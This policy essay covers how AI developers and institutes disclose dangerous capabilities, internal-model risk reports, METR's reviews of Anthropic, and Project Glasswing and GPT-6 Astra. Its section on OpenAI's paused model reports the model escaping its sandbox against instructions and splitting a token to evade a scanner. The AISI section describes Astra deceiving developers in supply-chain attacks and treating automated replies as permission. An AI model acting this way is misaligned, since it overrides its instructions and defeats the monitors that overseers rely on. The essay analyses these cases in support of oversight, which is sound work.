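Even a necessary skill may be weak evidence of danger. Many models can pursue a goal and reason about themselves, so an institute would learn almost nothing from a report that another one can. In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O'Brien and colleagues warn that companies facing vague definitions may report too much to avoid liability. They point to the American hotline for child sexual abuse material, which has struggled to manage the reports it receives. Institutes would probably have to ignore reports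 from the earliest zones or collect them in periodic summaries.

A model can also pass through several zones between tests. Shevlane and colleagues observe in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) that some abilities appear only in larger models, so tests on smaller models can miss them. Others go unnoticed in a model that people already use. GPT-3 had been available for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step could greatly improve its performance.

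Mythos Preview shows how quickly this can happen. In April it failed AISI's other simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", which targets industrial control equipment. It got stuck in the office part of the network, so the test revealed little about its skill with the equipment. By 21 May AISI had tested a newer version, which finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. A test in which each step depends on the previous one cannot measure a later skill until the model completes the earlier steps. Testing skills separately would help, as would testing more versions during training.

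The measured zone also depends on how much computing the tester uses. AISI allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. A developer that tests with little computing could honestly report a model as several steps further from the red line than it is. Any shared list of zones would also need to set how much computing testers use, which Pistillo and Stix do not discuss.

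Officials cannot fill the gaps by extrapolating. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

Scheming poses an additional problem in the last zones, because a model that can sandbag may do so on the test meant to detect sandbagging. The reports would become least reliable just before the red line, so institutes would have to give more weight to the earlier zones, where a model has not yet learned to mislead its testers.

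### Would early reports speed up a race?

Shevlane and colleagues feared that sharing test results before release would make competitors less careful. Models that do well on tests of dangerous skills tend to be good at other things too, so a company that saw a rival's results might realise it was falling behind and cut its safety work to catch up. The researchers therefore suggested that developers promptly tell each other when a model fails to behave as intended, but report dangerous skills only when a model crosses a high threshold, and withhold the details until release. This is nearly the opposite of reporting every precursor as soon as it is detected.

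Pistillo and Stix reply that a neutral institute can keep the results from competitors. If nothing leaks, this answers most of the objection, because Shevlane and colleagues designed their policy for reports between developers. The need to prevent leaks also explains why the proposal emphasizes security so much.

But governments also compete, and Pistillo and Stix want institutes to warn each other across borders. Shevlane and colleagues also worried that a striking result might prompt states to invest in new weapons or hacking programmes. They cite the remark that the most valuable secret about the nuclear bomb in the 1940s was that it was possible. A tearline would not remove this danger, because it leaves out the method but still reveals that the capability is possible.

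An early report would add less to a race when competitors are already close. GPT-5.5's result on the 32-step attack came out at most four weeks after Mythos Preview's. OpenAI was evidently already working towards such a model, so a confidential notice to an institute would hardly have changed its plans. The objection is stronger when one developer is far ahead or has discovered something that the others did not think worth trying.

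### Telling the public or telling defenders

Two months before Pistillo and Stix's paper, *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (Ball and Kokotajlo, 2024) proposed telling the public when a company first observes a major new capability in a model. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had disagreed about SB 1047, a California AI bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, but agreed that the public knew too little. Under their proposal, the company would disclose only that the model had the capability, without explaining how the model acquired it. The US institute could make the announcement so that the company stayed anonymous.

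Their argument is mainly about power. They think companies could build world-changing systems almost entirely in secret, with perhaps a few senior officials aware of them, and they consider this incompatible with republican government. Pistillo and Stix's scheme would create much the same situation for the most serious findings, and because they set aside the question of public disclosure, they do not answer this objection.

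Ball and Kokotajlo would have companies tell more people, though probably later. A company would make an announcement when a model reaches a threshold in the company's own safety plan, which may happen long after the first precursors appear. A company with a lax plan would announce very little. Ball and Kokotajlo also want legal protection for employees who report violations or extreme risks. Pistillo and Stix propose no such check on a company that detects a precursor and doesn't report it.

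The value of a public notice depends on what people can do with it. O'Brien and colleagues argue that defenders have time to prepare only if attackers either don't know about a capability or can't get a model that has it. After a public announcement, attackers know about the capability, so defenders have time only if access to the model is restricted. But a confidential report to an institute doesn't reach the millions of organisations that run networks. When AISI published Mythos Preview's results, it advised organisations to install security updates, control who has access and keep logs. Most organisations could have used that advice months earlier, and it would have given attackers little help.

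The government coordinator, or clearinghouse, that O'Brien and colleagues proposed is better suited than either plan to warning the people who must respond. They shaped the idea through interviews with 66 experts. Developers, contracted testers, independent researchers and government evaluators could all report to it, so a warning would not depend on one company's honesty. The clearinghouse would also have to sort out legal obstacles. For example, someone who gets a model to reconstruct nuclear secrets might commit a crime by receiving the answer.

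In the proposal's cyber scenario, the developer notices a leap in its model's hacking ability partway through training. A hostile state builds a similar model a year later, but its attacks achieve very little because the first model has already helped officials find and fix the major flaws.

A year now looks optimistic. In July 2026 AISI found that the leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, matched the hacking skill of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The hostile state in the scenario could use open-weight models that others developed. This strengthens the case for counting from the first precursor, and Pistillo and Stix define precursors more carefully than O'Brien and colleagues do. The two proposals would work well together, with the zones determining when a developer reports and the clearinghouse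 deciding whom to tell next.

### What has happened since

Pistillo and Stix wanted a reporting framework in place before the Paris AI summit of February 2025. The month before the summit, in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, Pistillo (2025) was still asking standards bodies to draw up a common list of precursors, and suggested that the Frontier Model Forum could go first with a preliminary agreement. The zones appear to have been the least influential part of the proposal. Anthropic's 2025 proposal for industry transparency requirements still tied the system card to deployment.

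*Executive Order 14409*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, comes closer to the idea of early contact. It told officials to design a voluntary framework for frontier models. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* that a developer may ask the government whether a model still under development falls within the framework. The developer may also give officials access to the model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. However, no test result obliges a developer to contact the government.

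The order also creates a clearinghouse, which SiliconANGLE (2026) describes as a voluntary effort to find, rank and fix software flaws with the help of AI. O'Brien and colleagues' plan has a similar name but would mainly collect evidence about what models can do, while the new clearinghouse deals with weaknesses in the software that models might attack. The clearinghouse could help a hospital's supplier fix a flaw, but a report that a model had learned to chain together 20 steps of an attack would not obviously belong there.

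Britain's institute, AISI, has adopted the proposal's early testing but largely ignored its call for secrecy. It tested Mythos Preview before release, then published the scores that Pistillo and Stix would have protected increasingly strictly. Cooperation between institutes has also grown. AISI announced agreements with Australia in May 2026 and Germany in June, and assessed the hacking skills of the Chinese model Kimi K3 together with the American institute in July. An early-warning pipeline would require more trust, because one institute would have to pass on what a developer had told it in confidence about an unfinished model.

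## Reports on models used only inside the company

Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April 2026. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives this as an example of internal use, which typically lasts weeks or months.

A model can already do harm during this period. A thief who copies its weights escapes the filters and monitoring on the company's servers. Staff also let new models work as agents on the company's code and computers, where a misaligned model (one that pursues goals its developer did not intend) could do more damage than in a customer's chat window. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic judged that misalignment was more likely to cause a catastrophe through the company's own use of its models than through outside use. After its test agents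 broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. A model that helps with AI research can also speed up work on its successor, which leaves less time to check each new model before the company relies on it.

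All of this has been possible for weeks by the time a company publishes a system card. If the company never releases the model, it may not publish a card. METR argued in January 2025 that testing before public release was not an adequate framework for managing AI risk, because models can be dangerous before they are released.

### OpenAI's account of a paused model

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* on a new model that its staff had begun using and that could work alone for very long periods. OpenAI said the model had disproved a conjecture in geometry but had also misbehaved in ways that the company's existing tests had not caught.

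In one case, OpenAI had the model take part in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the model instead followed the contest's instructions to post on GitHub, a public site for code. It was working in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have kept it from posting anything outside. Earlier models had given up, but this one spent an hour finding a flaw that let it through.

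In another case, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked it after detecting an authentication token, which works like a password. The model then split the token in two, disguised the halves and rejoined them when the program ran. It told the user it was doing this to get around the scanner. A monitor that checks one action at a time can miss this, because each step may look acceptable.

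OpenAI paused internal access. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions better during long sessions, and built a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can stop a session. It then replayed a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity.

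Some of these examples are debatable. The model tried, without a good reason, to connect to machines belonging to other employees. It also issued a command to end every process it had permission to end on its machine, and the command had no effect only because it timed out. OpenAI gave no figures for how often the model misbehaved or what share of the bad actions the new monitor caught, so outsiders cannot check the company's judgement.

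The post gives only relative dates, so the delay is an estimate. OpenAI had announced the geometry result "about two months" earlier, or around 20 May, and had restored access to the model "several weeks" before the post. The failures came before the pause, which lasted long enough for OpenAI to write tests, retrain the model and build a monitor. The public therefore learned of the failures at least several weeks after they happened, and probably about two months after. The delay could have been longer, because OpenAI did not say when internal use began.

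The model's GitHub submission was public all along. OpenAI quickly closed it, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record entries cited it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 produced one of those entries while another company was testing Claude. Anyone could see the training method, but they could not have learned from the submission alone that a model had escaped from its sandbox to publish it.

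Other developers could act on the post, for example by testing whether their own monitors notice a divided token. Officials had less use for it, because by the time it appeared OpenAI had already decided to pause the model, change it and return it to use.

### What an internal-use report contains

Maheshwari and colleagues want developers to write a report whenever they start using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and to argue that this use is safe. They wrote their guide for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, mainly as a manual for developers' safety teams. One report should satisfy California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which all expect developers to plan for the risks of internal use and to describe their safeguards and the remaining risks.

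Under the guide, serious harm requires three risk factors to be present together. The guide covers two sources of threat, the model itself and people inside the company. A developer has to explain what the model could do, whether the model or an employee might be inclined to misuse that ability, and what would stop them. For OpenAI's model, this would have meant reporting how well it could find flaws in a sandbox, how often it ignored restrictions, which passwords and machines it could reach, and how much of its work the monitors covered.

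A table in the guide lists indicators for each combination of factor and threat. The indicators about insiders are mainly for regulators to read in confidence. This makes sense, since a spy could learn what to avoid from a public list of the signs a company watches for. The developer can generally limit the report to its most capable or riskiest internal model.

Officials would have learned about OpenAI's model earlier from a report of this kind, but they would not necessarily have learned about the problem with the sandbox. OpenAI had not found that problem in its tests, so a report written on the first day of internal use would probably have left it out. The developer would have to update the report as it learned how the model behaved.

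### California's confidential summaries

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to assess the catastrophic risks of using their own models internally. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The developer must send summaries of these assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and gives the office in writing. Incident reports are separate and have much shorter deadlines.

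The public does not receive these summaries. The office must give developers a confidential way to submit them and limit access to staff with a specific need to know. The summaries are exempt from public-records requests. The public can still read how a developer manages the risks of internal use, because the developer's published safety framework must explain this.

Three months between reports is long compared with the period of internal use. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview by 24 February at the latest. If the company had sent its summaries at the end of each quarter, officials would first have read about the model five weeks later, a week before the announcement. Under the trigger that Maheshwari and colleagues propose, Anthropic would have reported in February.

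*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, explains that the state trusts companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. Checking is more limited for models used internally. The office receives a summary of the company's self-assessment, and the law gives it no power to stop the company from using the model.

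Companies' own legal paperwork may not add much information about internal models. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic's policy work, complains that the "compliance framework" Anthropic wrote alongside its main safety policy contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the complaint in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic's most detailed public account of internal risk comes instead from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which is voluntary.

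### Anthropic's report of August 2026

Anthropic published the 186-page report on 14 August, covering the period up to 15 July. It deals with misalignment, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. It also revealed Model 2, an internal model that Anthropic had no plans to release, as The Next Web noted in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The public might never have learned about Model 2 from system cards alone.

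In the misalignment section, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be good at causing harm covertly, and that the forms of misalignment it knows about would do little damage. It thinks it very unlikely that a model has severe misalignment that affects all of its behaviour and that nobody has noticed. It also argues that if a model did misbehave, monitoring and other controls would probably prevent a catastrophe. An appendix describes these controls, including programs that read records of the agents' work afterwards and others that block an action as it happens. Anthropic admits that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which would weaken much of the evidence for good behaviour.

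Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in February. It also disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on 133 million contractor chats. The public learned about this gap at least three months after it had closed. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier and had to revise its previous risk assessment. A company's honest assessment of its own risk can therefore be wrong if the company mistakenly believes a safeguard is working.

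The same commentary points out that the public version leaves out some details about gaps in monitoring. There is a good case for this, since an intruder or a later model trained on the report could use them. Anthropic also withheld evidence about how quickly its research was speeding up, including test scores for unreleased models.

### What METR saw

METR reviewed two sections of the August report under quite different conditions.

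| | Misalignment | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Date of review | 20 October 2026 | 5 November 2026 |
| What METR saw | Anthropic's internal version of the report | A private version of the report, extensive internal data and interviews with staff |
| Anthropic's control | Could veto the review or redact any part | Could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so |
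| Changes before publication | No redactions; minor changes after Anthropic's feedback | Redactions, with METR describing those important to its conclusions |

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight". They could check whether Anthropic's reasoning was coherent and whether the public version of the report fairly represented the internal one, but not whether the internal version left anything out.

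Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely. In the August report, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached this point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time".

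METR spent about 11 weeks on Anthropic's data. Its best guess was that by October the company was improving its models twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, including the majority of the evidence METR found most convincing. METR conceded that readers have to rely on its judgement much more than is ideal.

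Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat printed in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but wrote that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. Both reasons may be sincere, but because they support the same redactions, an outsider cannot tell how much Anthropic would have published if safety had been its only concern.

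Earlier reviews dealt with redactions differently. METR's October 2025 review of a pilot report found the redactions justified on balance. For a report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, METR read five passages missing from the public version, saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), on Anthropic's February report, did not judge whether leaving out the non-public evidence was appropriate, and readers can't detect that kind of omission by looking for blacked-out passages.

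METR's November review also came late, 113 days after the date it assessed. In that time, Anthropic finished training two more internal models, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Staff using the most capable one estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months before. These informal estimates are probably generous, but they suggest how much progress a company can make while outsiders are still studying its July models.

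### Can a reviewer vouch for the rest?

The obvious objection to these reports is that a company chooses the evidence, sets the threshold and then assesses itself. An outside reviewer who sees more than the public can correct some of this, and METR has not simply approved what Anthropic sent it. In May 2026, METR found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected Anthropic to change the public version as a result. In November, METR disagreed with Anthropic about the threshold.

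In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to step aside. He adds that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic could take back any authority METR has over it.

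METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it free use of their models. It depends more on access, because a company that dislikes a review can decline the next one. METR's terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined how companies used AI agents internally, let any participant withdraw silently before approving the use of its private information, so readers could not have known whether a company with bad results had left. METR acknowledged that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

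Gyges is right about authority but goes too far in dismissing the reviews altogether. Without METR, the public would have had only Anthropic's word that it had not reached its threshold. METR's opinion is worth more when its staff can ask for evidence than when they receive a finished document. It is worth little on matters that neither METR nor the company has examined, such as the eleven-month gap in the biological filters. Someone has to examine the systems themselves to find a fault like that, as METR's researcher did with Anthropic's agent monitors in March. METR's June 2026 progress report adds that monitoring the researcher's notes as well would have exposed the attack on the monitors almost immediately.

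### Evaluators with desks at the company

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check safety practices, report incidents and help assess the training process as well as finished models. He committed Anthropic to this immediately, and OpenAI promised to do something similar.

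Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR, an outside evaluator, on 15 October. Reuters reported the terms in a story NDTV ran as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They may not see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted content.

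Other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic is creating three levels of access, and METR is the only evaluator at the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit at the lowest level, is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic could protect dangerous details just as well without a veto by redacting them and letting SecureBio publicly challenge the redactions. Anthropic says it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the review.

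Neither of METR's autumn reviews tested the new arrangement. Jurkovic and colleagues had started theirs under the old terms, and McCandlish described the research review as separate from the embedded evaluators. With evaluators already inside the company, METR could in principle begin assessing a model when staff first use it and avoid much of the delay.

OpenAI was further behind. In mid-October it had still not carried out its plan, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Reuters had reported that week that both companies wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, although Anthropic had since become more flexible. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, in which one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found several new vulnerabilities.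 This access was useful, but a short project on one system does not fulfil OpenAI's September promise.

Even at Anthropic the team has only six people, and Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, expects them to spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. Anthropic compares the scheme to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but Krell points out that banks get whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. Bank examiners also work for a regulator that can order a bank to change its behaviour. If METR's staff decided a model was too dangerous for internal use, they could tell Anthropic and publish their view, but they could not make the company stop using it.

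## Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra: cyber defenders before the public

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both restricted the release of models that were unusually good at hacking. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing. OpenAI offered GPT-6 Astra to paying customers but reserved the most advanced hacking functions for a small group.

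Repairing a software flaw requires almost the same facts as exploiting it, mainly where the flaw is in the code and what input triggers it. Kolt and colleagues' idea of giving each recipient a different version of a report therefore works badly here, because a report without the dangerous details would be useless to the programmer fixing the flaw. The order in which people find out matters more, and the software's maintainer (the company or volunteers responsible for it) should hear first. Defenders should likewise be the first to get a model that can find flaws, so that they can repair their software before attackers have anything comparable.

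### From discovery to repair

Security researchers have a custom for this, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. It usually goes like this:

1. The finder reproduces the flaw to make sure it is real, and judges how serious it is.
2. The finder tells the maintainer in private how the flaw works, sometimes with a suggested patch.
3. The maintainer checks the report, writes a patch and releases it.
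4. One of them publishes an advisory, a notice telling users which versions to replace. Many advisories carry a number from a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE).
5. Once users have had time to update, the finder publishes the technical details.

The programme's first progress report, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), gives the usual disclosure deadlines. The finder publishes the flaw 90 days after discovering it or, if a patch comes out within that time, about 45 days after the patch. Users need the extra weeks after a patch because attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw.

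One flaw Mythos Preview found was in wolfSSL, an encryption library on billions of devices. An attacker could have used the flaw to forge the certificates browsers rely on to recognise genuine websites, and so run a fake bank site that appeared genuine. By 22 May the flaw had a patch and a CVE number, but Anthropic was still withholding its full technical analysis.

From 1 January 2027, Anthropic will shorten its deadlines for disclosing flaws it reports. Under its new policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, it aims to share details of serious flaws after 30 days and of others after 45, or when a patch comes out if that is sooner. It will generally withhold the full technical details until 30 days after the patch. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days. If someone is already exploiting the flaw, the target drops to 7 days.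 If a maintainer doesn't answer within 15 days, Anthropic will take the report to an outside coordinator.

A good argument for moving faster is that other people, including attackers, may find the same flaw first. VulnCheck, a security company, noticed that several flaws in Anthropic's public records already had patches when Anthropic reported them. Similarly, the firm AISLE had found a flaw in OpenSSL, another encryption library, and supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report.

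### Who got Mythos Preview, and what everyone else heard

Many of the partners had already been using the model for several weeks when Anthropic announced the programme in *Project Glasswing* (2026) on 7 April 2026. Anthropic named eleven partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in free use of the model. It had also been discussing the model's hacking skills with US officials.

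On the same day, the public learned that the model existed, how well it did on tests, and that it had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic described a few that already had patches. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

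For many unpatched flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a string of characters computed from the description of the flaw. Nobody can recover the description from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recompute the hash to check that the text hasn't changed. Anthropic now keeps a ledger of these hashes, which had 7,349 entries on 2 November. Each entry starts as a hash and a date. Anthropic adds a severity rating after telling the maintainer about the flaw, and the name of the software when the disclosure period ends.

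This is a neat way to prove that a company is withholding something specific, but a hash can't show that the flaw is real or serious. Readers also have to take the date partly on trust, because it comes from Anthropic's own records and may be earlier than the day the hash first appeared in the ledger.

Fortune (2026) reported at launch that partners would share what they learned with the wider industry, but their confidentiality terms required them to keep findings inside the programme. A partner that found a flaw in shared software was therefore not free to warn another company that used it. Anthropic changed the terms in May. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported that partners could now share findings, tools and code with regulators, open-source maintainers and the general public if they followed responsible-disclosure practice.

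According to Tech Brew, Anthropic told the Wall Street Journal that the partners had originally asked for confidentiality and that it had adapted the terms as the programme matured. Anthropic also faced some political pressure. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* describes concern among lawmakers in Washington that the restrictions could hinder wider defence, and a letter from Congressman Josh Gottheimer to Dario Amodei. A partner may have good reasons to hide weaknesses in its own products until it has fixed them, but these are weaker reasons to stop it from privately warning others, which the usual disclosure custom already allows.

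On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries were joining, which brought the total to roughly 200. Anthropic chose organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new group included organisations in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, sectors the first group had not covered well. Each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could use the model. NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also got access, according to a Financial Times report that Techzine cites.

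### More reports than repairs

Anthropic also used its models to search open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse and volunteers often maintain. The table compares the company's figures from May, some of which are preserved in a message on the security site Openwall (2026), with those on a dashboard that Anthropic (2026) last updated in November.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
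|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Of those, reported without an independent check | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Projects receiving reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |

Between the two dates, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and released a little over three patches a day. Even if every patch up to November had fixed a flaw reported by 22 May, 967 of those early reports would still have had no known patch more than five months later. Their 90-day deadlines had all passed by the end of August.

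These numbers make the situation look somewhat worse than it is. Anthropic can miss patches that maintainers release without an advisory. Maintainers also choose not to fix some flaws, such as those in code that an attacker can't normally reach. Some of the unchecked reports are probably false alarms, although outside security firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. These factors seem unlikely to explain most of the gap, and Anthropic wrote in May that it was adding to an "already-overloaded security ecosystem".

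Anthropic also stated in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That average can only cover flaws that maintainers had already patched, which at the time were 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Those 75 were presumably the easiest to fix or belonged to the best-staffed projects.

Organisations with paid security teams did much better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. *Navigating Mythos and Project Glasswing Findings* describes how Red Hat, which sells open-source software to businesses, has a central team that assesses and fixes flaws. A volunteer who maintains a small library in the evenings has to assess and fix flaws alone, while also sorting through worthless AI-generated bug reports. Several maintainers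 told Anthropic they were badly short of capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly.

Slowing down also carries a risk. By November, outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws but reported only 1,862 of them to maintainers. Some of the others were already known, and Anthropic may have reported some itself, but it acknowledges that limited capacity has left many confirmed flaws unreported. A spy agency would want to steal a list of confirmed flaws in widely used software, and the list becomes more valuable the longer those flaws go unreported.

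Anthropic has tried to help fix security flaws as well as find them. It gave $4 million to open-source security organisations in April. In August it added a $35 million fund, which ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) describes as credits for using Claude. Credits can pay for a model to draft a patch, but a person who knows the project still has to check that the patch doesn't break anything.

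A shared team of people may be more useful. In June the Linux Foundation launched Akrites, a joint response team for critical open-source projects, with about 20 founding members including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), it will also give these projects a single standard disclosure process, so maintainers don't need to follow a different one for every AI company.

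Anthropic's new 30-day deadline will take effect while many maintainers are already missing the 90-day one. Anthropic promises in the policy to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it large numbers of reports. But if maintainers don't fix flaws faster, Anthropic will have to grant many extensions or publish flaws that attackers can still use.

### GPT-6 Astra and its two versions

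OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. With the right tools, a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write programs to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In one test, Astra broke out of a browser's protections and ran commands on the computer running the browser.

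OpenAI revealed that Astra had discovered and used two previously unknown flaws during another test, but did not say what they were because it was still reporting them to the maintainers. OpenAI handled individual flaws as Anthropic did, but handled access to the model differently.

OpenAI first gave the full functions to a small group of "alpha testers", who protect critical infrastructure. Fortune (2026) reported that they included the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted-access programme, but OpenAI declined to name them. It planned to widen this access later through Daybreak Blue, part of its cyber defence programme. On 3 September OpenAI released the ordinary version to selected organisations in the programme, and paying ChatGPT users and software developers were due to get it within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

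OpenAI trained the public version to refuse advanced hacking requests and added filters and monitoring. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick the model, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The filters and monitoring would have to stop the rest, about one request in twelve. OpenAI warned that these safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive work.

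OpenAI's approach with Astra depends much more on safeguards than Anthropic's did with Mythos Preview in April, because anyone with a subscription can use Astra. An outsider who wanted to misuse Mythos Preview first had to get access to it. A single reliable jailbreak of Astra could give every customer the restricted functions. Anthropic wrote in May that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos Preview. In September, OpenAI concluded that its safeguards were strong enough to release Astra.

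The two companies' arrangements have since become more alike. In October, Anthropic introduced three levels of access for security professionals to its newest models (Anthropic, *Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Ordinary customers can ask its general models to look for flaws in their own code, but filters may block requests to analyse malware or check that an exploit works. Approved users face fewer of these filters.

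### The British results came after release

Britain's AISI tested Astra before its public release, but published its post about one set of results on 28 September, 25 days after the launch. Those tests used a simulation to check whether the model would attack unauthorised targets. The filters meant to block such attacks were switched off.

Astra carried out a complete supply-chain attack, slipping malicious code into software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for the older GPT-5.5. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes how Astra invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated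 this as approval even though it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Astra still occasionally completed an attack after AISI clarified the limits in its instructions.

OpenAI had given customers a very different impression on 1 September, when it called Astra its "most aligned model to date". In OpenAI's own test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding security systems in 56% of cases and Astra never did. Both AISI's test and OpenAI's ran without the safeguards in force, so their absence can't explain the disagreement. The tasks were different, and AISI cautions that a model may behave differently when it suspects it is in a simulation, which could affect OpenAI's result too. A customer deciding how much freedom to give Astra would have wanted both sets of results.

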